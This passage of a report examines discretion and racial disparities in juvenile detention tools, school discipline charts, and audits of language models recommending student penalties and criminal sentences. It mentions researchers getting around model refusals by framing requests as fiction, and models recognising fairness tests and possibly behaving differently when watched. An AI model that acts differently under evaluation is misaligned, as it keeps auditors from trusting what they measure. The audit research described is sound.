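There is less evidence on whether overrides differ by race. The best study seems to be Peter Lehmann, Ryan Meldrum and Mark Greenwald's analysis of 56,913 Florida cases from 2012 to 2015. According to *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024), the study found that Black young people were more likely than white ones to get a harsher disposition than the matrix recommended, but found no such gap between Hispanic and white young people. Following the matrix more closely might therefore have narrowed the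 gap between Black and white young people, although it would not have corrected any bias in the offence or the risk score.

### Effects on detention and placement

*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough review of whether these tools reduce detention. It covers 22 studies, 13 of them about young people, that compared cases with and without a tool. Nine of the 13 juvenile studies found that detention or placement fell. Across the adult and juvenile studies with enough data to combine, the odds of being locked up were 37% lower with a tool.

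But 13 of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. Many didn't check whether the young people before and after the change were similar, and incarceration was already falling across the country. Sites in the Casey Foundation's initiative also introduced alternatives to detention at about the same time as the form. When Viljoen and colleagues removed the weakest studies, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. They rated the strength of the evidence that tools reduce detention as low.

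New York City's results are hard to attribute to its scoring form alone. Vera Institute of Justice's *Juvenile Detention Reform in New York City* credits the city's reforms with a 25% fall in detention at arraignment (the first court appearance) and a 30% fall in rearrests of young people whose cases were still open. But the city had also built new community programmes for judges to use, and a form that recommends supervision at home can't do much without a programme to provide it.

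The better-designed research on the SAVRY and YLS/CMI had mixed results. Gina Vincent and colleagues studied six juvenile probation sites and found that placements fell at two, stayed about the same at three and rose at one. The share of young people placed fell from 46–47% to 31–33% at the first two sites and rose from 8% to 21% at the last. Like sentencing guidelines, an assessment may move unusually high or low placement rates towards the middle, which would benefit children in harsh counties but harm those in lenient ones.

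Any benefits can also disappear when the public mood changes. Florida adopted a detention form that at first helped reduce detention. After a teenager became a suspect in the killing of a British tourist, courts broadened the grounds for detention, and officials apparently loosened the form's criteria to match. Researchers who later examined the form described it as an obstacle to reform.

Viljoen and colleagues found that reoffending didn't rise at the sites where detention and placement decreased, though it didn't reliably fall either. Locking up fewer children without any increase in crime is still an improvement.

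### Effects on racial gaps

A tool can predict equally well for Black and white young people and still give Black young people higher scores on average. Researchers call it test bias when a tool predicts better for one group than another, and disparate impact when its use widens the gap in outcomes between groups. Lawson and colleagues cite a review of 24 juvenile studies in which tools predicted reoffending about equally well across racial groups. This is evidence against test bias, but the studies often measure reoffending by arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour.

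In *Racist Algorithms or Systemic Problems?* (2020), Vincent and Jodi Viljoen argued that disparate impact should be tested separately, by comparing decisions made with a tool to decisions made without one. Higher scores for Black young people don't establish disparate impact on their own, because judges and probation officers without a tool also judge who is dangerous, and their judgments may be more biased.

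The 2019 review found only six studies that reported results by race, all of them on detention before trial. The racial gap narrowed in two and widened in two. Five of the six had a serious risk of bias, so the reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes Portland, had the most encouraging results. After the county adopted its form, detention admissions fell by 57% for Black young people and 41% for white ones. The county had chosen the items with race in mind. For example, officers checked whether a responsible adult was available rather than whether the child's parents lived together. But the form originally gave seven points, on a 12-point scale, for having no known ties to the community. Staff noticed that this raised scores especially for Latino children, because many were afraid to reveal where their undocumented parents lived.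 The county cut the item to three points and kept monitoring it.

The Casey Foundation found in 2017 that detention at its sites had fallen for both white children and children of colour, but more for white children.

Lawson and colleagues later reviewed 21 studies, most of them about adults awaiting trial. Eight found that a tool had reduced racial disparities, or would have if officials had followed it, and ten found no effect. Three found disparate impact, although in one of these white people got the longer sentences. These results are better for the tools than those of the 2019 review, but only six of the 21 studies were of high quality. "No effect" can also mean that a large gap stayed just as large. The Florida study of harsher dispositions is among the ten, even though it had no data from before the matrix and so couldn't show whether the gap had changed. Vincent co-wrote both reviews,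 so they are not entirely independent.

As with school suspensions, part of the gap can arise earlier, in who gets scored. Baltimore police used to request detention for most of the young people they arrested, while police elsewhere in Maryland sent many similar cases to the juvenile department on paper. The city accounted for 7% of the state's juvenile complaints but 42% of the young people in the study by Schlossman and colleagues, and 97% of those from Baltimore were Black. Partly for this reason, the researchers kept only items that predicted at least one outcome both in Baltimore and in the rest of the state. But the new form puts 40% of Baltimore's young people in the moderate-risk group, up from 14% on the old one. Even if every item is equally accurate for everyone, the form will affect Black children more if police bring more of them in to be scored.

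### Zero tolerance, charts and bans in schools

Schools have tried to control discretion with zero tolerance, penalty charts, and bans on suspending students for defiance. These bans remove one option but leave the other penalties available.

Many states and districts adopted zero tolerance in the 1990s. Its supporters thought school violence was rising sharply, but Skiba and colleagues note that later evidence showed it had been stable. In *Estimating the Effect of State Zero Tolerance Laws on Exclusionary Discipline, Racial Discipline Gaps, and Student Behavior* (2016), Chris Curran compared changes in states that adopted laws requiring schools to expel students for certain offences with changes in other states. The laws were associated with a rise of half a percentage point in district suspension rates, with a larger rise for Black students than for white students. Principals didn't consistently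 report fewer behaviour problems.

Even when a penalty is mandatory, administrators decide what counts as a weapon or an assault, which could explain the larger rise for Black students. A law of this kind may also encourage administrators to be stricter about offences it doesn't cover. Curran's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bans on suspension for minor offences have had mixed results. Overall suspension rates changed little after California's ban, described earlier. In 2012, Philadelphia stopped allowing out-of-school suspension for low-level misconduct, such as swearing and breaking classroom rules. Matthew Steinberg and Johanna Lacoe found in *The Academic and Behavioral Consequences of Discipline Policy Reform* (2017) that this had no lasting effect on the number of suspensions for such conduct. Many schools didn't fully comply, and racial disproportionality in the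 district increased.

New York City had more success when it ended suspensions for non-violent disorderly behaviour in middle schools the same year and replaced them with less disruptive responses. In *Discipline Reform, School Culture, and Student Achievement* (2023), Ashley Craig and David Martin compared schools that had often used such suspensions with schools that hadn't. Over three years, maths scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more in the first group. The gain was small, but students who were unlikely to have been suspended also benefited, which counts against the worry that leniency towards disruptive students harms their classmates.

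The effect of penalty charts in schools is much less clear. A district that introduces a chart often trains its staff and adds alternatives to suspension at the same time, so a later fall in suspensions could be due to any of the three. Few studies isolate the chart's effect. Florida's matrix and Alabama's worksheets offer some guidance, but a school has no judge, usually no defence lawyer, and much less reliable records.

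### How referrals build up to a suspension

Many school charts prescribe a harsher response each time a student gets another referral. Suppose two students, Ana and Beth, each defy a teacher once every two weeks for 32 weeks, in exactly the same way. Teachers write up Ana every second time and Beth every fourth time. The school's chart for defiance works like this:

| Referral | Response on the chart | Ana reaches it in | Beth reaches it in |
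|---|---|---|---|
| First | Call home | Week 4 | Week 8 |
| Second | Detention | Week 8 | Week 16 |
| Third | One day of in-school suspension | Week 12 | Week 24 |
| Fourth | One day out of school | Week 16 | Week 32 |
| Fifth and later | Two days out of school each time | Weeks 20, 24, 28 and 32 | Never |

By the end of the year, Ana has had twice as many referrals as Beth for the same behaviour, but the school has sent Ana home for nine days and Beth for one. Staff have followed the chart every time. An inspector who compared students with the same offence and the same number of earlier referrals would find that the school had treated them identically.

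If the chart gave the same response to every referral, Ana would get twice Beth's punishment, which is still unfair but far less so. Clearing the count halfway through the year would also help. Ana would then reach the fourth referral once in each half and miss two days in total, while Beth would miss none, so the gap would shrink from eight days to two. But a school could no longer respond as firmly to a student who really was misbehaving more and more often.

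The example assumes that teachers refer Ana at the same rate all year. But her growing record could make them quicker to write her up, especially if they respond as the teachers in *Two Strikes* did to a second infraction by a student with a Black-sounding name. Each referral would then make the next one more likely and its punishment more severe.

Maryland's detention form can produce a similar loop. The boy who stole the car got two of his five points because an officer had put him on community detention nine months earlier. Community detention is now the default for moderate-risk young people, and the new form more than doubles the size of that group. Anyone placed on it starts with two extra points if police bring them in again within two years, even if they didn't need supervision the first time.

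## What language models recommend

Nobody can inspect a language model, as they could a penalty chart, to see which words in a referral will change the penalty it recommends. Researchers have to find out by experiment, usually by giving the model many slightly different versions of the same case and comparing the answers.

### From a referral to a penalty

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust them with further training that rewards answers people find helpful and acceptable. Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, also one token at a time.

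Suppose the assistant principal in the phone case pastes the referral into an AI assistant and asks what to do. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the model gives "detention" a probability of 60%, "one-day suspension" 30% and "call home" 10%. If the answer is drawn at random according to those probabilities, about three in ten identical requests will produce a suspension. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most likely answer come up more often. At a temperature of zero, that answer should come up every time, but in practice the answers still vary a little.

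Anything in the request can shift these probabilities. A model is probably more likely to recommend suspension if the teacher writes "verbally abused staff" instead of "swore when asked for phone". The student's name can matter because the training text links names with race, nationality and class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether models discriminate when making decisions, gave two models only names in one check. They rated Hispanic-sounding names as foreign-born 70% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 10% for names associated with Black or white Americans. The training text probably also includes many accounts of real punishments, along with any prejudice behind them.

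The wording of the question also matters. "How long should I suspend him?" assumes a suspension, unlike "What should happen next?" Users can also give the model a role. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in American criminal cases and found that the political ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

### Changing one detail

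In a counterfactual audit, a researcher changes one detail in a disciplinary referral that shouldn't affect the punishment, such as the student's name, and compares the model's answers. Economists developed the method by sending employers identical job applications under white- and Black-sounding names. The two copies of the referral describe exactly the same behaviour, whereas two students in the same fight may have behaved differently.

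The researcher has to repeat each version many times, though. If a model recommends suspension in 30% of its answers regardless of the name, one answer for Connor and one for DeShawn will still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The researcher would need about 350 answers for each name to reliably detect a real increase from 30% to 40%.

A model may also respond differently to a name that suggests a student's race than to a referral that states it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers.

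Even a perfect audit tests only the model, so it can't detect a slant in how teachers describe different students.

### ChatGPT 3.5 on ten school incidents

Kush (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline*, audited ChatGPT 3.5 with ten short referrals, on matters ranging from a student's refusal to stand for the national anthem to suspected drugs in a locker. Each referral had five versions that differed only in whether the student was white, Black, Hispanic, Asian American or Native American. Kush entered them over three months, some time before May 2025.

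Two professors of educational administration and two high school teachers rated ChatGPT's advice for clarity, suitability for the student's age and agreement with federal guidance on discipline. Average ratings ranged from 4.2 out of 5 for the drugs case to 4.8 for the anthem case, in which ChatGPT advised against any punishment. It recommended suspension and mediation for a student who had punched another in the nose. It often advised principals to hear the student's side first, contact the parents and consider counselling. These ratings suggest the advice was sensible and conventional, though nobody compared it with what a principal would have written.

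The advice on dangerous or possibly criminal conduct was mostly the same for every group. In the drugs case, all five students got the same list of steps. In the fight case, the white student's list began with "suspension" and the other students' lists began with "immediate suspension", but the rest of the text was identical.

ChatGPT's advice varied more for vaguer offences, where teachers' judgments also differ most. For frequent defiance, it suggested outside support only for the white student, and cultural sensitivity for everyone else. For frequent disrespect, it advised enforcing consequences only for the white and Black students, but suggested trying restorative measures before suspension for every student except the white one. The white student therefore did better in the defiance case and arguably worse in the disrespect case.

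Kush interprets these differences as subtle racial bias, but they could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report how many times each version was run, and its summary lists five versions reviewed for each incident, so there was probably only one answer per version. If a piece of advice appeared in 70% of ChatGPT's answers regardless of race, five answers would differ on whether to include it 83% of the time. Each answer also contained several pieces of advice, so an unbiased model would produce many such differences. The steps for suspected drugs may have stayed the same because they are so standard that ChatGPT gives them almost every time.

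The paper's text is also inconsistent with its summary table. The text describes racial differences in the advice about disrespect and about a T-shirt with a drug-related lyric, but the table lists none. For the drugs case, the text describes identical advice, but the table shows more leniency for the white student. The study is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT 3.5 could give sound advice, but it can't establish whether that advice was biased.

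### Two invented girls

Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as more mature, more defiant and more to blame than white girls of the same age. Psychologists first studied it in adults. Castleman and Korolova looked for it in OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models between November 2024 and April 2025 (*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, 2025).

Models often refuse to say whether a Black girl or a white girl deserves a suspension. The researchers got around this by asking for fiction. In one version, the model had to invent profiles of two students called Erin and Latasha, including their age, grades, attitude and personal problems. Both girls were "acting out", and the model had to give one a suspension and the other a detention. The researchers varied the names and calculated a score:

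*score = share of Black-named girls suspended − share of white-named girls suspended*

GPT-4o scored 0.16. Since one girl in each pair gets the suspension, the two shares add up to 100%, so about 58% of the suspensions went to Black-named girls and 42% to white-named girls. A score of zero would mean an even split. In a separate task, the model had to decide which of two girls had committed a minor crime and which had been wrongly accused. These are the scores, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level:

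| Model | Suspension, Black and white names | Suspension, Latina and white names | Suspension, Asian and white names | Guilt, Black and white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16* | 0.12* | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09* | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14* | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.08 |

The paper's introduction says that the models presumed Black girls guilty more often, but the results section reports that none of the differences in presumed guilt is significant. Castleman and Korolova suggest that developers may have worked harder to remove bias from answers about crime.

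GPT-4o's results also depended on how directly the researchers asked. When they asked it to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "defiant" and "danger to others", it gave Black girls lower average ratings than white girls, while the other models gave Black girls higher ones. A test that only asked GPT-4o directly would have missed the bias in its suspension recommendations.

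Some of the smaller scores may be less certain than they look. Each task used 240 prompts. If these formed 240 independent pairs, chance alone would produce a score at least as far from zero as Llama 8B's 0.09 about one time in six, and a score at least as far from zero as GPT-4o's 0.16 about one time in 75.

The more important limitation is that the models made up the misbehaviour. In an example from Llama 70B, Erin talks back to teachers, while Latasha gets into a fight and damages property. Suspending Latasha is defensible on those facts, and the bias is in the story the model wrote. A school normally supplies the facts itself, so the experiment doesn't measure whether GPT-4o would punish two girls differently for the same conduct. The experiment is more relevant when an administrator gives a model a one-line referral and asks for a full suspension letter, because the model may then make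 up details about the student's attitude.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

In 2025, Common Sense Media tested two products for teachers, MagicSchool's Behavior Intervention Suggestions and a Google Gemini tool for generating behaviour strategies. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the researchers wrote a prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and entered it 50 times with white-sounding names and 50 times with Black-sounding names, half of them boys' names and half girls'.

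They concluded that the plans for students with Black-sounding names were more punitive and those for students with white-sounding names more supportive. Gemini's plan for Annie, for instance, emphasised consistent positive reinforcement and consistent responses that would not escalate the situation. Lakeesha's plan called for "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for desired behaviour. Kareem's was limited to defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours.

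Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the findings. But Google turned off the shortcut to its tool in Google Classroom while it did more testing. MagicSchool, which advertised its assistant as "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices", said it tells users not to enter students' names.

Common Sense Media repeated its prompt far more often than Kush apparently did, and it tested tools that teachers were using. But the three plans prove little by themselves, since two plans for Annie would also differ from each other. Neither Chalkbeat nor Common Sense Media's online summary gives figures for how often the plans differed or explains how the researchers decided that one was more punitive. With 50 plans per group, the test could reliably detect a difference in a feature such as positive reinforcement only if it appeared in one group's plans roughly 25 to 30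 percentage points more often. The companies' denials are just as hard to judge, because Chalkbeat's article gives no details of their tests.

Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, pointed out that the problem was visible only across a large sample. A teacher who asks for one plan has nothing to compare it with.

### Chinese criminal cases in 177,100 versions

The most extensive audit of recommended penalties covers adult crime in China. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started with 1,100 real court documents and listed 65 characteristics that shouldn't affect a sentence, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They changed one characteristic at a time, leaving out combinations in which it could legally matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. This produced JudiFair,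 a dataset of 177,100 versions of the cases, which they used to ask 16 models to recommend sentences.

The researchers compared only versions of the same case, much as the studies of students compared those involved in the same incident. They used the logarithm of the prison term, which keeps a few very long terms from dominating the results.

Changing a characteristic altered the sentence in roughly one case in six, even at a temperature of zero. Some of these changes are random, so the researchers also tested 96 specific comparisons for each model. At a 10% threshold, about ten would look significant by chance. Of the 15 models tested at zero temperature, 14 had more significant differences than chance could plausibly explain. The models' biases tended to match those earlier researchers had found in real courts. Women usually got shorter sentences when the defendant's sex made a difference,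 and people with rural household registration tended to get longer ones. Some models also responded to the parties' sexual orientation, which Chinese court documents usually don't mention, so court records can't be the source of every bias.

The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by an average of about 65 months. Models that agreed more closely with the human sentences tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues think a model that learns how courts sentence people also learns the courts' inequalities. If they are right, a school district that trained an assistant to match its past suspensions could reproduce the bias in those decisions.

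However, the way bias was measured may explain part of this result. The measure was the number of characteristics that had a statistically significant effect, and such effects are easier to detect when a model's sentences vary less at random. Suppose one model always adds a month for rural defendants, while another adds a month on average but its sentences vary by a year in either direction for no reason. Both have the same average bias, yet the test would detect it much more easily in the first. This could also be why models that changed their answers more often appeared less biased.

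Newer and larger models were no less biased than older and smaller ones. But most of the 16 were small or medium-sized and didn't produce reasoning before answering, so this is weak evidence about the largest recent models.

### A sympathetic defendant

Finding bias in a model doesn't show that it is more biased than the officials it would advise. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared a model with judges directly by giving GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The judges had to decide whether to uphold an international court's conviction of a military officer for aiding war crimes.

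Some judges read about an officer who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while others read about one who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the court. These details were irrelevant to the legal question, which was whether a conviction required the officer to have directed his help specifically towards the crimes. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling on this question supported the conviction.

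The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the officer was unsympathetic, and the earlier ruling had no significant effect on their decisions. In 100 runs, 25 for each combination of officer and ruling, GPT-4o instead tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the officer's character made no significant difference. When the officer was sympathetic but the ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

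Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that GPT-4o was the worse judge, since few people would prefer students to experienced judges. That doesn't follow for this task, because professional judges may be better in most respects and still be worse at ignoring something irrelevant. However, 31 judges is a small sample.

The experiment was about a legal question, not a penalty. Remorse and hardship often should count when choosing a punishment. If the student in the phone case was waiting for news of a parent in hospital, an assistant would be wrong to ignore this. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. Its explanations then mentioned the officer's good conduct, but its decisions still didn't favour him.

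Other models gave mixed results. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic officer, and so was GPT-4.1 at one of two temperature settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. The subtle details that made the officer sympathetic were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. This weakens Posner and Saran's suggestion that GPT-4o may have missed those details because it could handle only summaries of the longest documents. In Wu's simulated juries, an emotional statement from the defendant could lead to a harsher verdict.

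Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, compared five models from 2025 with human results from earlier research. People tend to rate someone as more moral if that person has been a victim. In a minor case about a broken iPad, being a victim raised all five models' ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people. A school assistant with this tendency might too readily believe a student who reports being hit.

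Prestige mostly affected the models' sentences less than people's. Psychologists call this kind of influence the halo effect. People gave a doctor who embezzled money about eight months more in prison than a lower-status worker. Three of the four models that answered gave the doctor and a receptionist sentences within about three months of each other, but DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor nearly 13 months more. The choice of model affected the sentence more than the defendant's job did. DeepSeek gave the receptionist an average of about two years, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly four. Liu ran each prompt only ten times, and the human figures come from somewhat different scenarios, so small differences between models and people mean little.

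### Vague descriptions

A referral may describe a student in only a few words, such as "disruptive and disrespectful". Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how much this lack of detail matters in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2, short descriptions of students and asked multiple-choice questions about college prospects, placement in advanced classes, behaviour and other matters. Some descriptions gave grades, attendance and the number of disciplinary incidents, while others used only general phrases such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged". Each description had 15 versions, one about "a student" and 14 that also labelled the student by race and sex, social class or immigrant background.

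Adding a label to a vague description changed the answer by an average of 0.19 points on a four-point scale. When the description included concrete facts, the change was only 0.07. The models seem to rely more on group associations when they have few facts. But DeepSeek Reasoner was still noticeably biased when it had ordinary grades and attendance figures.

The bias often favoured minority students. When the description was vague and negative, the models rated Black boys 0.56 points higher for gifted programmes than the unlabelled student. Nearly every labelled group benefited here, so the models may partly have been rating any student with a stated background more leniently. Black girls also did better than the unlabelled student in college advice when the models were given only the label. However, Hispanic boys did worse in some contexts, and the models marked poor students down the most.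 Given only a label, they rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the unlabelled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above.

Favouring a minority student is still bias if race shouldn't count. It might offset a teacher's prejudice in some cases, but the model can't identify which referrals were unfair, so it would also favour students whose teachers had described them accurately. If a model is too lenient with Black students in half of cases and too harsh in the other half, its average racial gap could be zero, which would hide both errors.

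GPT-5.2 was the least biased of the six models, with a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 labelled groups. Adamczyk and colleagues also asked how severe a student's discipline should be, but they didn't report the answers separately, so we can't assume the same pattern holds for penalties.

### Models released in 2026

Schools and courts have mostly moved on from the models in these audits, and the results don't reliably apply to their replacements. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on selecting students in which both the size and the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model. Castleman and Korolova found more bias in GPT-4o than in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet the later GPT-5.2 did well in the counselling study. An old audit can reveal a kind of error that models make, such as inventing worse behaviour for a girl with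 a Black-sounding name, but its percentages apply only to the model and prompts tested.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and the urgency of medical cases, changing only the person's name. They planned 36 comparisons between white and other applicants, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black-sounding names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after the correction.

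The order in which applicants were listed affected the models' rankings at least as much as race did. Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a place. A similar effect could occur if an administrator pastes in a list of permitted penalties and asks which is best.

These results are encouraging, but models may behave differently when a test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names and asked what the request was for. The models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they always ranked the four applicants equally. They also gave equal rankings when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the identical qualifications, rather than recognition of the test, may explain the result. To disguise the test, the researchers mixed names with applications of different quality. In hiring, the researchers still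 found no racial penalty and could rule out all but a very small one. For loans and medical cases, they couldn't rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found.

AgentFairBench, the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's applications, had also found little evidence of bias. Four of its 34 comparisons were significant after correction, and names associated with white men scored lowest in all four. Neither audit tested punishments. A model that treats job applicants equally might still be influenced by a student's name when deciding whether "disrespectful" conduct deserves a suspension, particularly since a referral contains much less information than a résumé.

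### Asking the same question again

An assistant could be unbiased on average and still give two students different penalties for the same conduct. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured this kind of unreliability in 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variations, and asked each model every question six times. The tasks included following simple instructions, counting objects in a picture and spotting a false assumption.

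The five most reliable models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers calculated that these models would get all four variations right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, 85.8% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, scored 91.2% on a single try and 63% on the 16-answer measure.

If errors were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy on each try would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than they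 would be for easy questions in general.

The models did better without pictures, which is how most referrals would reach them. The nine most reliable ones got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of the text-only groups. But those questions had correct answers, whereas the phone case has several permitted penalties. A model might consistently identify both detention and suspension as permitted and still have no strong basis for choosing one, so small changes in wording could easily change its recommendation.

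Consistency also depends on the kind of answer the user asks for. Adamczyk and colleagues repeated part of their multiple-choice test five times with DeepSeek Chat and found a high correlation between runs (0.89). Answers varied much more when Sierra Liu asked for numbers. In a lawsuit against a prestigious company, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million in compensation. In a murder case, the models' ratings of how likely they were to impose a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. An assistant may therefore be more consistent when choosing between detention and suspension than when setting a number of days.

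Suppose a district sends 1,000 cases just like the phone incident to an assistant that recommends detention 95% of the time and a one-day suspension 5% of the time. If administrators accept every answer, about 50 students will miss a day of school by chance. Human administrators could easily be less consistent. But a district that tested only for consistency might prefer an assistant that always suspended DeShawn and always gave Connor detention, since each boy would get the same answer every time.

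## How officials use the advice they are given

If an AI assistant recommended the same penalty for DeShawn and for Connor, an adult would still decide whether to follow it. An assistant principal could accept a recommended suspension for one boy and give the other detention, punishing them unequally despite the same advice. Researchers have studied such decisions for years, mostly among judges who receive risk scores.

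### Four responses to a recommendation

Suppose the AI assistant in the phone case recommends two days' suspension, and the assistant principal has learned that the student was waiting for news of a parent in hospital. If she imposes the two days because the AI recommended them, she shows automation bias, which means following automated advice when other available information should have led to a different decision. She could also ignore the advice and do what she would have done without it. Or she could follow recommendations to suspend students she already thinks of as troublemakers and override them for other students. Researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it agrees with a prior belief or stereotype.

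The fourth response is easy to miss because it would look like independent judgment in the school's records. Without the advice, she would have called the student's home. After reading "two days", she chooses one day and feels she has been lenient. This is anchoring, in which a suggested number influences people even when they don't follow it.

Anchoring, the influence of a number on a later judgment, affects professionals even when the number is meaningless. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always three or nine. Participants who rolled three gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled nine gave about eight. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026)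 calls this work seminal. A number from an AI assistant could plausibly have more influence than dice because it seems to be based on the case, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Telling automation bias from justified reliance

An official who accepts every recommendation isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a judge has to predict whether each of 100 defendants will return to court, and a tool makes its own predictions:

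| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right without the tool | 55 | 15 |
| Judge wrong without the tool | 25 | 5 |

The judge is right 70 times on her own. If she always follows the tool, she is right 80 times, although she gets 15 cases wrong that she would have got right alone. If she knew exactly when to trust the tool, she would be right 95 times. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities if they record only how often she agrees with the tool.

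To fill in the table, a researcher needs to know what the judge would have decided without the advice, what the advice was, and what the right answer was. Calling any of the 15 errors automation bias also requires knowing what other information the judge had. Randomly assigning which cases get advice helps show what the judge would have decided without it, because similar cases without advice show what judges do on their own. The right answer is harder to get, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

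Advice about penalties is even harder to assess, because no later event shows whether the student with the phone should have had detention or a day's suspension. Researchers can get around this by studying advice that is incorrect under its own rules. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl did this in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012). About 10% of the worksheets that gave Maryland judges an advisory sentence contained arithmetic errors, so some judges saw a recommendation that was too high or too low for the case.

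The mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed. For drug offences, the recommendation's direct effect on sentences was about half of what the overall correlation between the two suggested. For violent offences, judges responded more to mistakenly low recommendations than to mistakenly high ones. For property offences, the errors had no detectable effect, perhaps because judges knew those cases well enough not to need the worksheet. This is good evidence that officials sometimes follow wrong advice they are free to reject, and that familiarity with a type of case may make them less likely to do so.

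### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The most detailed record of officials receiving advice in real cases comes from Kentucky's bail system, although bail isn't a punishment. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the state has scored defendants' risk with formulas since 1976. In June 2011, a law required judges to consider the score and recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation if they gave a reason.

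Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, The Intercept (2020) reported. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges returned to their earlier habits. The number of people who got out of jail changed much less, probably partly because some defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway. According to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but they rose by only 4. Missed hearings and new arrests also increased slightly.

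Judges elsewhere have ignored advice too. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found that judges departed from recommendations to release people as much as 66% of the time, according to Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's *Judging Risk*. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) attributed Kentucky's lack of progress on detention partly to judges who disregarded a later tool and kept requiring money bail from people at low or moderate risk.

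It would be a mistake to conclude that the recommendations did nothing. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and those with 14 as high risk, although their estimated risks were almost the same. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants money bail just below this line than just above it. But some of that difference came from the "moderate" label, and fewer of the people below the line had felony convictions. Both had also been true before the law, when there was no recommendation and the difference was 6.5 points. So Albright subtracted one from the other:

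*effect of the recommendation = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points*

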